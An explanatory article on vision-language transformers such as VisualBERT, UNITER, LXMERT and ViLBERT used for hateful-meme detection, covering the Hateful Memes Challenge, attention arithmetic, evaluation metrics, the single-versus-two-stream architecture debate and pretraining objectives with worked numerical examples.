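# Vision-Language Transformers and Their Ensembles in Hateful-Meme Detection

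## What a hateful-meme classifier has to do

A hateful-meme classifier sorts memes into hateful and harmless ones. A meme here is an image with text laid over it, and a hateful meme attacks people on the basis of a protected characteristic such as religion, race or disability. Around 2020 the leading tools for this were vision-language transformers, neural networks that take in an image and a text together. Five of them, VisualBERT, VL-BERT, UNITER, Oscar and LXMERT, came out in 2019 and 2020. Their developers designed them for general tasks, such as answering questions about photographs, and other researchers later adapted them to memes. In the Hateful Memes Challenge, a competition that Facebook AI held in 2020, all five prize-winning entries were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several trained models into one.

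In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) explain the difficulty with an example that is mean rather than hateful, because they found it distasteful to print real hate speech so prominently. The sentence "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment and a photograph of a skunk is harmless, but together they make an insult. Replacing the skunk with roses turns the meme back into a compliment, while keeping the skunk but changing the words to "skunks have a very particular smell" makes it a remark about animals. Kiela and colleagues call such a harmless near-copy of a hateful meme a benign confounder, and they put many of them into the competition's dataset.

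A simple way to build a classifier is to train one model on the texts and another on the images, then average their scores. *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020), the Facebook AI post that launched the competition, calls this late fusion and describes it as easier to build but less effective where the meaning depends on both parts. Another example from Kiela and colleagues pairs the sentence "look how many people love you" with a photograph of a tumbleweed. Averaging fails here because the text and the image are each harmless alone, and the insult comes from combining them.

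| | Photograph of a tumbleweed | Photograph of a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| "Look how many people love you" | mean | harmless |
| "Look how many people hate you" | harmless | mean |

Three of these combinations follow Kiela and colleagues, and the fourth, the hostile sentence over the crowd, is added here. Suppose a text model gives the "love" and "hate" sentences scores L and H, an image model gives the tumbleweed and the crowd scores T and C, and a meme's score is the sum of its two parts. The scores of the two mean memes then add up to (L + T) + (H + C), and those of the two harmless memes add up to (L + C) + (H + T). These totals are equal because they contain the same four numbers. If both mean memes scored above some cut-off and both harmless ones below it, the mean memes' total would be larger, so no choice of the four numbers can separate the two groups. Giving the text more weight than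 the image does not help, because the weights affect both totals equally. A classifier has to combine the sentence and the picture before it computes a score, which Facebook AI calls early fusion.

In the competition's version of the task, a system receives an image and its text, which the organisers had already extracted, so it need not recognise letters in the pixels. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, which should be higher the more likely the meme is to be hateful. Kiela and colleagues count as hateful violent or dehumanising language, claims that a group is inferior, calls to exclude or segregate it, and mockery of hate crimes. An attack on a celebrity is not hateful if it has nothing to do with a protected characteristic, and neither is an attack on a terrorist organisation, but equating that organisation with an entire ethnic group is hateful. The task therefore requires some knowledge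 of the world as well as the ability to combine words and pictures.

### The parts of the machinery

A transformer works on a list of vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (such as "tumble" and "weed"). It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. These numbers are adjusted during training, and tokens with similar uses come to have similar embeddings. The program also adds numbers that encode each token's position, because the order of the words would otherwise be lost.

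Vaswani and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer. Its central operation is attention, through which the vector of each token draws information from the vectors of all the others. From every token's vector the network computes three new ones, a query, a key and a value. To update the token "smell", it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the input. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results; it is large when the vectors point the same way.) It divides each dot product by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the keys, and applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The new vector for "smell" is the average of all the values under these weights. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and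 V, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

For example, suppose the keys have length 4 and "smell" can draw on only two vectors, one for the skunk and one for the grass behind it, with dot products of 4 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the updated vector for "smell" comes mostly from the skunk. Without the division, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.02. In a real model, where the vectors are much longer, omitting the division would often put nearly all the weight on one token, which makes training harder. A transformer stacks many such layers, so later layers work on vectors that already mix word and picture.

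Devlin and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, applied the transformer to text in a form that all five meme models took over. In BERT each token draws on the tokens after it as well as those before it. Every input also begins with an extra token that stands for no word, the CLS token (short for "classification"). Because this token has no content of its own, its vector in the last layer can serve as a summary of the whole input. A classifier then needs only that one vector, c. A small final layer multiplies it by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

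score = σ(w·c + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) divides BERT's training into two phases, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, the developers have a great deal of unlabeled text, so they create training tasks from the text itself. In the main task, BERT predicts a random 15% of the tokens from the rest. Of these tokens, 80% are replaced with a blank marker, 10% are replaced with a random token, and 10% are left unchanged. The developers use this mixture because the blank marker never occurs in fine-tuning, where a network trained to predict only at blanks would face unfamiliar input. In the other task, the network receives two sentences and predicts from the CLS vector whether the second followed the first in the original document, as it does half the time.

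Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of the task at hand. It is essential for the CLS vector because, as Devlin and colleagues caution, the vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until then. Earlier training has shaped it only for predicting whether one sentence follows another.

The main reason to use pretraining for memes is that labeled examples take a long time to produce. Annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each finished meme in the Hateful Memes dataset, or about 4,500 hours for 10,000 memes. Yet 10,000 examples are far too few to teach a large network both English and what everyday objects look like. Kiela and colleagues therefore intended the dataset for fine-tuning and testing pretrained models, not for training models from scratch.

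Unlike text, a photograph has no words to split into tokens. The models of 2019 and 2020 handled this with an object detector, a separate network that draws boxes around the things in an image, labels each one, for example as "animal" or "tail", and produces a vector for each box. The models use this vector, called a region feature, for images the way they use an embedding for text. Kiela and colleagues, for instance, used a detector called Faster R-CNN, trained on Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have marked and described the objects.

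The simplest kind of ensemble averages the scores that several separately trained models give to the same meme.

### Ranking memes and deciding about them

Researchers can evaluate a classifier's scores as a ranking or as a set of decisions. The usual measure of the ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers multiply the figure by 100.

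If a classifier scores two hateful memes at 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones at 0.55, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one hateful and one harmless meme. The hateful meme at 0.9 outranks all three harmless ones. The hateful meme at 0.4 outranks those at 0.3 and 0.1, but not the one at 0.55. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Now suppose a moderator removes every meme that scores above 0.5. This removes the memes at 0.9 and 0.55 and leaves the other three. One of the two removals is wrong, and the meme at 0.4 should have been removed. Three of the five decisions are correct, so the accuracy is only 60%, although the ranking looked rather good.

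The gap arises because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy also depends on where the cut-off falls among them. Squaring every score in the example preserves their order, so AUROC is still 0.83, but the harmless meme at 0.55 drops to 0.30, below the cut-off, and accuracy rises to 80%. Moving the cut-off on the original scores also changes accuracy but not AUROC. At 0.6, the moderator removes only the meme at 0.9 and misses one hateful meme. At 0.35, the moderator catches both hateful memes but wrongly removes a harmless one. Accuracy is 80% in both cases, but a platform would be unlikely to consider the two outcomes equivalent, and AUROC can't be used to choose between them.

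Kiela and colleagues recommend AUROC as the main measure, with accuracy alongside it because half of their test memes are hateful and accuracy is easier to interpret. The two measures are not directly comparable. DrivenData, which hosted the competition, reports on its *Hateful Memes* page that the five best entries reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84, with accuracies of 70 to 75%.

Late fusion improved AUROC only slightly on these memes in the tests by Kiela and colleagues. A BERT model given only the text scored 69.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, and averaging its predictions with those of an image model raised the score to 69.3. VisualBERT, which fuses text and image early, reached 75.4 after pretraining on images with captions.

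### From 2019 to 2026

VisualBERT, LXMERT, VL-BERT and UNITER appeared in August and September 2019, and Oscar followed in April 2020. Facebook AI opened the Hateful Memes Challenge on 12 May 2020 with a prize pool of $100,000. The phase that decided the prizes took place in October 2020 and used memes that no entrant had worked with before.

Later systems moved away from object detectors. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image network and a text network trained together so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) describes vision-language representations like CLIP's as the standard basis for meme classifiers. Researchers typically keep CLIP's two networks and train a smaller component on top to combine the two vectors and return the score.

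Large multimodal models, which are large language models that also accept images and answer in text, are the more recent alternative. In the procedure described in *Beyond Hate* (2026), the model encodes the image as visual tokens, a language model processes these jointly with the text tokens, and the prompt asks whether the content is "Hateful" or "Neutral". Because the model answers in text, it can also give reasons, which moderators want. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *ExPO-HM* that systems that explained before deciding did worse than the same kind of model fine-tuned to give only a verdict, until the team changed the training to follow the way human moderators learn a written policy.

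Fine-tuning still makes a large difference to these models. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on the Hateful Memes data. Its accuracy was 63.4% as released and 75.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the labels. It reached 83.5% when they trained it first on background knowledge about the memes, then on the labels, and finally on the cases where it was least certain.

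Larger general models without any such training have a mixed record. Sharma and Patil tested four of them, all current in spring 2026, on 354 memes about Covid-19 and allowed only the answers 0 and 1. Accuracy ran from 62% for Kimi K2.6 to 79% for Claude Opus 4.6, against 88% for Sharma and Patil's own CLIP-based classifier. This test may understate what the general models can do, because they were given no examples. In *PEST* (2026), the older GPT-4o received a few examples in its prompt and reached a macro-F1 of 80.25% on the Hateful Memes data. Macro-F1 balances missed memes against false alarms and averages the result over the two classes. Because the metric and dataset both differ, this result doesn't show how much of the gap a few examples would close.

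## How the models read an image and a text together

Suppose the skunk meme had a longer caption, "Love the way you smell today, did you just shower?" To score the meme, a model has to relate this sentence to the animal in the photograph. The five models named above first convert the caption and the photograph into vectors of the same length, so that a transformer can apply the same operations to both. Two closely related models, ViLBERT and ERNIE-ViL, work in a similar way. Kiela and colleagues tested ViLBERT on their dataset. *Vilio* (Muennighoff, 2020) describes the competition's second-place entry, which used ERNIE-ViL, a 2020 model from the Chinese company Baidu.

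### From a meme to a list of vectors

An object detector, usually Faster R-CNN, processes the photograph first. It proposes many boxes, gives each a confidence score, and forwards the highest-scoring ones. In the skunk photograph, one box might enclose the whole animal, another its tail, and a third the grass.

Developers choose how many boxes to keep. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) keeps 36 for every image, because a constant number avoids padding short lists with empty entries. *ViLBERT* (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019) keeps between 10 and 36, depending on how many pass a confidence threshold. For memes, Muennighoff extracted sets of 36, 50, 72 and 100 boxes and gave different sets to different copies of the same model. Extra boxes help, but by less and less as the number grows. *VisualBERT* (Li, Yatskar and colleagues, 2019) varied the number on NLVR2, a task in which a model judges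 whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. Accuracy was 64.8% with 9 boxes per image, 66.7% with 36 and 67.4% with 144.

The region feature of a box typically has 2,048 numbers. They do not record where the box lies, so most of the models add its location separately. Suppose the photograph is 800 pixels wide and 600 high, and the skunk's box runs from the point (200, 150) to the point (600, 450). Dividing by the width and height of the photograph gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75, which is the whole location in VL-BERT. ViLBERT and ERNIE-ViL add a fifth number, the share of the photograph that the box covers, here 0.25. UNITER uses seven, because it also includes the width and height of the box, 0.5 and 0.5. (A linear layer could work out the width and height from the corners by subtraction. It could not work out the area, which is a product.)

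The base versions of these models mostly use word vectors of 768 numbers, as the smaller version of BERT does. A matrix of about 1.6 million weights, trained with the rest of the model, therefore projects each region feature from 2,048 numbers down to 768. In UNITER, a second matrix maps the region's location to 768 numbers, and the model adds the two results. LXMERT rescales the two results so that neither dominates, then averages them.

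BERT's tokenizer splits the caption into ten words, a comma and a question mark. A CLS token at the start and a separator token at the end bring the total to 14 text tokens. BERT represents each token as the sum of three embeddings, for its word piece, its position and its type. The type embedding separates a first sentence from a second, and vision-language models also use it to tell text from image. Image regions have no natural order, so the models use each region's location in the image instead of a position in a sequence.

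With 36 regions, the meme is now a list of 50 vectors. Some models add another vector for the whole photograph, which the counts below exclude.

### One attention map, four blocks

Attention now runs over all 50 vectors, so the table of dot products between queries and keys has 50 rows and 50 columns. After a softmax over each row, the row for "smell" holds its attention weights on the 14 text tokens and the 36 regions. If the text vectors come first in the list, the table divides into four blocks.

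| Block | What draws on what | Size | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text–text | text tokens on text tokens | 14 × 14 | 196 |
| Text–image | text tokens on regions | 14 × 36 | 504 |
| Image–text | regions on text tokens | 36 × 14 | 504 |
| Image–image | regions on regions | 36 × 36 | 1,296 |

Together these make 2,500 weights. A model the size of the smaller BERT has 12 layers, and each layer computes 12 such maps in parallel "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values. One meme therefore involves 360,000 attention weights, more than half of which connect regions with other regions.

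*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (Bugliarello et al., 2020) uses these four blocks to describe both families of models in one framework. A single-stream layer computes all four blocks together. A two-stream model computes them in separate steps, with self-attention for text–text and image–image and cross-attention for text–image and image–text. The two computations match exactly only if both streams use the same weights.

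Splitting the map changes the weights because the softmax then runs over fewer entries. In the earlier example, "smell" had scaled dot products of 2 with the skunk and 0 with the grass, which gave weights of 0.88 and 0.12. In a single-stream layer, the softmax also includes the other words. If "today" also scores 2, the skunk and "today" each get a weight of 0.47 and the grass gets 0.06. In a cross-attention layer, "today" is absent, so the regions' weights sum to 1 even when none of the regions has much to do with the word. Both kinds of layer add their output to the word's incoming vector, so its earlier information is not simply replaced.

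### The single-stream models

VisualBERT is the simplest of the models. It appends the image regions to the text and runs both through 12 standard BERT layers, starting from BERT's published weights. It gives a region no location unless the dataset states which words refer to which boxes, in which case the region receives the position embeddings of the words that refer to it.

Li, Yatskar and colleagues also tested whether words and image regions need to interact in every layer. They built a variant that processes the text alone and adds the regions only in one extra layer at the end. The variant scored 68.2 against the full model's 70.8 on VQA, a standard test with questions about photographs, and 64.6 against 67.4 on NLVR2. The difference was negligible on a task that only requires matching a phrase to a box. Hateful memes seem closer to the first two tasks, because their meaning depends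 on how the sentence and the picture relate to each other.

*VL-BERT* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) attaches an image feature to every element of the input. For an image region, it expands the four location numbers into 2,048 with sines and cosines, joins them to the region's feature and projects the result to the size of a word vector. Each word gets the feature of the entire photograph instead, so the vector for "smell" includes information from the skunk picture before the first attention layer.

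VL-BERT is also unusual in that training continues to update the detector's weights, which are usually frozen in the other models. In the test by Su and colleagues, this raised scores on their benchmark tasks by 0.1 to 0.4 points, a small gain for the extra computation.

UNITER follows VisualBERT's layout and adds the seven-number location. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a 12-layer version with 86 million parameters and a 24-layer version with 303 million. They consider the pretraining tasks its main novelty.

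*Oscar* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) adds a third input to the caption and the region features, the names of the objects that the detector found. These names, called object tags, serve as anchors between the caption and the picture. The paper gives the example of a photograph of a dog on a couch. The two boxes overlap so heavily that their region features are hard to tell apart, but the words "dog" and "couch" have clearly different embeddings. When the caption mentions a dog, the query for that word easily matches the tag "dog", since both are text and BERT's weights already relate them. The region that produced the tag is then likely to get more weight as well.

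The idea depends on captions that name what the picture shows. Li, Yin and colleagues found that in COCO, a collection of photographs with descriptive captions, image and text share at least one object in 49.7% of pairs and at least three in 12.9%. Meme captions often don't name what is in the picture. The skunk meme never mentions a skunk, and doing so would spoil the joke. Tags could still help there by giving BERT the word "animal", but the caption would have no matching word. When Muennighoff pretrained Oscar further on the memes, including the predicted objects and attributes did not help.

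### The two-stream models

LXMERT first processes the text and the image regions separately, the text through nine layers and the regions through five. Five cross-modality layers follow. Each starts with cross-attention, in which "smell" draws only on regions and the skunk's region draws only on text tokens. Self-attention within each stream comes next, so "today" can use what "smell" has just received from the picture. Finally, a small feed-forward network processes each vector on its own.

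For the example meme, each attention head computes these blocks:

| Stage of LXMERT | Blocks computed | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 9 text layers | text–text | 9 × 196 = 1,764 |
| 5 image layers | image–image | 5 × 1,296 = 6,480 |
| 5 cross-modality layers, first step | text–image and image–text | 5 × 1,008 = 5,040 |
| 5 cross-modality layers, second step | text–text and image–image | 5 × 1,492 = 7,460 |

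The total is 20,744 weights, compared with 30,000 for a single-stream model with 12 layers. Tan and Bansal gave the text more layers than the image because the region features already come from a 101-layer detector.

In ViLBERT, the image and text streams each compute their own queries, keys and values, then exchange the keys and values, which Lu and colleagues call co-attention. Image vectors have 1,024 numbers and text vectors have 768. According to *12-in-1* (2019), a later paper that trains ViLBERT on many tasks at once, the default model has 12 ordinary layers for text and 6 for images, connected by co-attention layers. Several layers process the text alone before co-attention begins.

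ViLBERT ends with two summary vectors, one from the CLS token and one from a token that represents the whole image. It multiplies them element by element and classifies the product. LXMERT classifies the CLS vector alone, since cross-attention has already brought image information into it.

*ERNIE-ViL* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) keeps ViLBERT's layout with few changes. It uses the same five location numbers and the same range of 10 to 36 regions. The base version has 12 text layers and 6 image layers, and the large version has 24 text layers and 6 image layers. The main innovation is in pretraining, where the model has to recover words for objects, attributes and relationships.

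| Model | Streams | Layers | Location of a region | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | one | 12 | usually none | regions simply appended to the text |
| VL-BERT | one | 12 or 24 | 4 numbers | image feature on every token; training updates the detector |
| UNITER | one | 12 or 24 | 7 numbers | separate projections for feature and location |
| Oscar | one | 12 or 24 | 4 or 6 numbers | names of detected objects as extra text |
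| LXMERT | two | 9 text, 5 image, 5 cross-modality | box coordinates | cross-attention, then self-attention, in each joint layer |
| ViLBERT | two | 12 text, 6 image, plus co-attention | 5 numbers | wider vectors for the image than for the text |
| ERNIE-ViL | two | 12 or 24 text, 6 image, plus cross-attention | 5 numbers | ViLBERT's layout with different pretraining |

Two-stream models have more parameters than single-stream ones. Chen and colleagues count 86 million for the base UNITER, 183 million for LXMERT and 221 million for ViLBERT, excluding word embeddings. *Are we pretraining it right?* (2020) gives 110 million for VisualBERT and 250 million for ViLBERT. The two counts roughly agree once the embeddings are added to the first, since 30,000 word pieces with 768 numbers each come to 23 million.

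### The dispute over one stream or two

Lu and colleagues gave three reasons for separate streams. Region features already come from a deep network, so they may need fewer additional layers than raw word embeddings. Regions in a photograph may also be less closely related than words in a sentence. Finally, adapting BERT's weights to dozens of image vectors could damage the extensive knowledge of language they encode.

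The ViLBERT paper compares its model with a single-stream baseline built from BERT and trained in the same way. ViLBERT scored higher on every task compared, with 70.6 against 68.9 on VQA and 72.3 against 69.2 on RefCOCO+, where a model has to find the object that a phrase describes. Both models had the same training data, but ViLBERT is more than twice the size of a single BERT, so part of its lead may come from the additional parameters.

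Su and colleagues concluded the opposite. They report that letting words and regions "interact early and freely", as VL-BERT does, beats the two-stream designs. Their figures only partly support this. The base VL-BERT beat ViLBERT on VQA, 71.2 to 70.6, and on a test of questions about film scenes, but it scored lower on RefCOCO+, 71.6 to 72.3. LXMERT scored higher than VL-BERT on VQA, with 72.4. Su and colleagues plausibly attribute that to LXMERT's pretraining on large amounts of question-answering data, but VL-BERT's extra pretraining on books and Wikipedia could explain its own wins in the same way.

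Chen and colleagues' UNITER, a single-stream model, outscored ViLBERT and LXMERT with less than half the parameters. It had also been pretrained on more varied data than ViLBERT. Published scores like these cannot show whether single-stream models are better than two-stream ones, because each team changed the architecture, the data and the training settings together.

Bugliarello and colleagues tried to separate these factors. They first pretrained ViLBERT, LXMERT and VL-BERT, using each model's official code, on the same 2.77 million image-caption pairs from the web collection Conceptual Captions, and the gaps between the models narrowed. They then rebuilt five models in one code base and kept nearly everything else the same: 36 image regions from one frozen detector, ten passes over the data, three pretraining objectives, one vector size for both image and text, and one fine-tuning procedure.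 The table shows the models' scores from a first run. In the two retrieval tasks, the model must find the photograph that matches a caption or the caption that matches a photograph, and the score is the percentage of cases in which it ranks the right one first.

| Model | Streams | VQA | RefCOCO+ | NLVR2 | Image retrieval | Text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | two | 68.7 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 59.8 | 76.7 |
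| LXMERT | two | 67.1 | 68.8 | 69.1 | 50.4 | 62.5 |
| VL-BERT | one | 68.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 57.9 | 68.5 |
| VisualBERT | one | 68.2 | 69.7 | 71.3 | 61.1 | 75.5 |
| UNITER | one | 68.8 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 60.9 | 74.2 |

On VQA, four of the five models score within 0.6 points of each other. LXMERT comes last, although it beat VL-BERT and ViLBERT on VQA in the published results. Its original recipe used twice as many passes over the data, and Bugliarello and colleagues suspect it needs them. This run was also an unlucky one for LXMERT, with a text-retrieval score ten points below its average over ten runs.

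That kind of luck affected every model. When the team fine-tuned each model ten times, changing only the random seed, the standard deviation was about 0.3 points, but the best and worst runs of the same model often differed by a point or more. Repeating the pretraining ten times also moved scores by more than a point on several tasks. Many of the improvements in the original papers are no larger than these differences, including the gain that Su and colleagues got from updating the detector. Few teams repeat their runs, partly because of the cost. Bugliarello and colleagues estimate that pretraining one model ten times and testing it on four tasks takes about $6,000 of rented computing.

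Because they had repeated runs, they could test the two families statistically. They left out LXMERT, so ViLBERT alone represented the two-stream models. Only text retrieval showed a significant difference between one stream and two, and they concluded that the families perform equally well. However, their threshold was strict, at 0.005 with a further correction for multiple tests. At the more usual 0.05, divided by five for the five tests, four of the five differences would have been significant. The small size of the differences outside retrieval supports their conclusion more than the significance test does.

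Performance differed significantly between individual models on every task. In this setup, VL-BERT, VisualBERT and UNITER differ only in how they turn the input into vectors, so that step must account for the gaps among them. VisualBERT, the only model without region locations, did clearly worse than UNITER on RefCOCO+, where a phrase may single out one of several similar objects. When the team swapped the input layers of ViLBERT and UNITER, neither layer proved better in general.

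A contrast set consists of test examples with small changes that reverse the right answer, much like the benign confounders in hateful-meme data. On the contrast set for NLVR2, LXMERT lost around 15 points, and the models that had clearly beaten it on the ordinary test set fell to roughly its level. Their advantage had come from regularities in the test data that the changes removed.

This study included no meme tasks, and all its models were base size with a frozen detector. Muennighoff's results on the Hateful Memes data are consistent with its findings, though they are limited evidence. On the 1,000 test memes, the AUROC was 75.8 for VisualBERT, 77.3 for Oscar and 78.7 for UNITER. The base version of ERNIE-ViL, which has two streams, fell in the middle at 77.0. Its large version reached 80.6, but it has twice as many text layers, and all of these models had different pretraining. Muennighoff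 wondered whether ERNIE-ViL's training would work even better with a single stream.

### What region features leave out

All seven models depend on the detector's output. The detector is trained to name objects from a fixed list, and the region feature comes from just before the layer that chooses the name. The feature can therefore contain more than the name, such as a colour or a texture, but the training does little to preserve distinctions that the list does not make. Li, Yin and colleagues ran into the limits of the list when they tested Oscar on describing unfamiliar objects, and took additional tags from the labels of a second dataset, Open Images.

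The distinctions missing from a detector's labels are often the important ones in memes. Muennighoff shows a hateful meme with a picture of E.T., the alien from the film, that becomes harmless when another image replaces him. A detector trained on everyday objects may well draw a correct box around the figure but have no way to identify him. It has the same problem with politicians, historical photographs and religious symbols that are not on its list of labels. Some competitors therefore used other systems to add labels for entities and faces.

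If the detector is frozen, training on memes cannot recover information missing from its region features. Updating the detector, as VL-BERT does, allows some adaptation but requires more computation during training.

Even a frozen detector requires considerable computation and storage. Researchers usually speed up training by running the detector once over every image and storing the results, so the large image network doesn't have to run again on each pass. At four bytes per number, 36 regions with 2,048 numbers each take up about 0.3 megabytes per image, or 3 gigabytes for 10,000 memes and 800 gigabytes for the 2.77 million images that Bugliarello and colleagues used. In moderation, a new meme has no stored features, so the detector has to process its image before the transformer can begin.

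Keeping more boxes to try to miss less of the image also increases the computation needed for attention. For the example meme, going from 36 regions to 144 increases the attention map from 2,500 weights to almost 25,000, because its size grows with the square of the input length. The same increase in boxes improved VisualBERT's score on NLVR2 by 0.7 points. By the end of 2020, Muennighoff was already asking whether transformers could work directly on the image, without a detector.

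## What the models learn in pretraining and from which data

An object detector can draw a box around a cat, but the feature it extracts from that box is not connected to the word "cat". The transformer learns this connection in pretraining, from millions of captioned pictures that nobody has labelled as hateful or harmless, or for any other task. Developers make training tasks from the picture-caption pairs themselves, mostly by altering a pair and training the network to reverse or detect the change.

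The example for all these tasks is a caption shortened from one by Yu and colleagues: "A woman is putting her little white cat on top of a brown car." Suppose it describes a photograph in which the detector has found 36 regions, including one for the cat and one for the car.

### Hidden words and hidden regions

All seven models use BERT's main task, masked language modelling (MLM), with 15% of the words hidden (here about two of the fourteen), but they can also draw on the image regions to predict them. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, w stands for the words, v for the regions and m for the hidden positions:

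L_MLM = −E log P(w_m | w_∖m, v)

For each hidden word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right word, and E averages this over the training data. If the hidden word is "cat" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. At 0.6, the loss is 0.51. The text alone, "her little white ...", could just as well continue with "dog" or "rabbit", so using the image region that shows the cat lowers the loss, and training strengthens the attention weights that link the word to that region.

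Any fluent reader can guess many hidden words without the picture, though, such as the one in "on ... of a brown car". A network that already guesses words well from text has less to gain from looking at the image. Tan and Bansal suspect that this made BERT's weights a poor starting point for LXMERT. With those weights, LXMERT had a lower loss for the first three passes over the data, but then a version started from random weights caught up. After fine-tuning, that version scored higher on both VQA (69.9 to 68.8) and NLVR2 (74.9 to 70.1). The other teams nevertheless started from BERT or, for ERNIE-ViL, from Baidu's own text model.

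Su and colleagues used text-only passages from books and Wikipedia for half of VL-BERT's pretraining examples, because the web captions in its other corpus are short and simple. The extra text raised the two scores on VCR, a test with long questions about film scenes, by 0.4 and 0.7 points. Scores on VQA and RefCOCO+, where the texts are much shorter, did not change.

Masked region modelling applies the same idea to the image. UNITER's pretraining sets the features of 15% of the image regions to zero and trains the model to recover information about them from the other regions and the full caption. Because a region feature is a list of 2,048 numbers, without the definite identity of a hidden word, Chen and colleagues tried three prediction targets.

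In masked region feature regression, the model predicts the 2,048 numbers. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and the true feature. In masked region classification, the model predicts the name of the object. Since nobody has named the objects, the detector's most confident label counts as the right answer. The third variant keeps the detector's probabilities for all labels, p, and compares them with the model's probabilities, q, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

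KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Suppose the program hides the cat's region, for which the detector gave "cat" 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and "rabbit" 0.1. If the model predicts 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, its loss is 0.69 under the second variant and 0.10 under the third. If the model reproduced the detector's probabilities, its loss would be 0 under the third variant but 0.36 under the second, because the second treats the detector's best guess as certain.

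In every variant of masked region modelling, the target comes from the detector, so the task cannot teach the transformer to recognise anything the detector misses, such as the alien in the E.T. meme.

Boxes also overlap, so a hidden region often remains partly visible in another box. For example, the box around the car may well include the hidden cat. Su and colleagues prevent this in VL-BERT by blanking the pixels inside the hidden box before the detector processes the image. VisualBERT and Oscar hide no regions.

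The evidence on how much these region tasks matter is mixed. LXMERT uses both feature regression and the detector's labels. It scored 74.9 on NLVR2 with them and 50.9 without them, which is about chance on a true-or-false task. But UNITER reached 74.8 on the same test after MLM alone. The two models differ in starting weights, architecture and data, any of which could explain the contrasting results.

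### Matching captions to pictures

Image-text matching (ITM) replaces BERT's task of judging whether one sentence follows another. Chen and colleagues take a correct pair and, for some examples, swap the picture or the caption for a random one from another pair. From the CLS vector the model computes a score s between 0 and 1, which should be high if the two belong together. With y = 1 for a true pair and y = 0 for a swapped one, the loss is

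L_ITM = −E [y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

If the example caption appears with a photograph of a cyclist and the model still returns a match probability of 0.9, the loss is 2.30. If the model returned 0.2, the loss would be 0.22. ITM also gives the CLS vector some training before fine-tuning, when most tasks, including meme classification, depend on it.

VisualBERT's matching task uses COCO, which has five captions for each photograph. Li, Yatskar and colleagues give the model a photograph with two captions. The first always describes the photograph. The second is another of its captions half of the time and a random caption otherwise, and the model has to predict which.

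Random swaps are mostly easy to detect. To reject the cyclist, a model only has to detect that the photograph shows no cat or car. It therefore gets little training on pairs that differ in a single detail, as a hateful meme and its benign confounder do. The matching task also treats a caption and a picture as "belonging together" only if the caption describes the picture. "Love the way you smell today" describes neither a skunk nor roses, so a model that is good at matching would probably reject both memes. Some meme classifiers still reuse the output layer trained for matching.

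Su and colleagues found that ITM did not help VL-BERT, so they dropped it. When they added it to the two masking tasks, both VCR scores fell (73.0 to 72.2 and 73.1 to 72.4), as did VQA (71.1 to 70.3) and RefCOCO+ (70.7 to 69.5). They suggest that the mismatched pairs disturb the other tasks. If the model has to fill in "cat" while the picture shows a cyclist, it learns to ignore the picture.

Other teams avoid that problem. ERNIE-ViL learns to predict words and regions only from true pairs. UNITER uses each batch of examples for a single task, so swapped pairs never reach the word-prediction task. Adding ITM to MLM improved UNITER's results on most tests. VL-BERT's scores also fell by only about as much as scores varied when Bugliarello and colleagues repeated a model's pretraining, although all four fell, which may suggest a real effect. The VL-BERT result is probably better evidence about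 how to combine the tasks than about whether matching is useful.

### Linking particular words to particular things

ITM gives one verdict on a whole pair. Several teams added objectives that work at a finer grain.

UNITER's word-region alignment treats the caption and the picture as two piles of goods and asks how cheaply one could be moved onto the other. This is the optimal transport problem. Each word and each region holds a share of the total weight, and a transport plan T states how much weight moves from word i to region j. The cost c of a move is one minus the cosine similarity between the two output vectors, so it is low when they point the same way. The loss is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

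L_WRA = min over T of Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ · c(wᵢ, vⱼ)

Take just two words and two regions, each holding half of the weight on its side, with these costs:

| | Cat's region | Car's region |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| "car" | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Moving each word to its own region gives a total of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. The reverse assignment gives 0.85, and spreading everything evenly gives 0.55. The loss is the lowest total, 0.25, and training reduces it further by drawing the vector for "cat" closer to the cat's region, without anyone having to mark which word goes with which region. For fourteen words and 36 regions, the plan with the lowest total would use at most 71 of the 504 possible links. Computing that plan exactly takes too long in training, so Chen and colleagues use an approximation.

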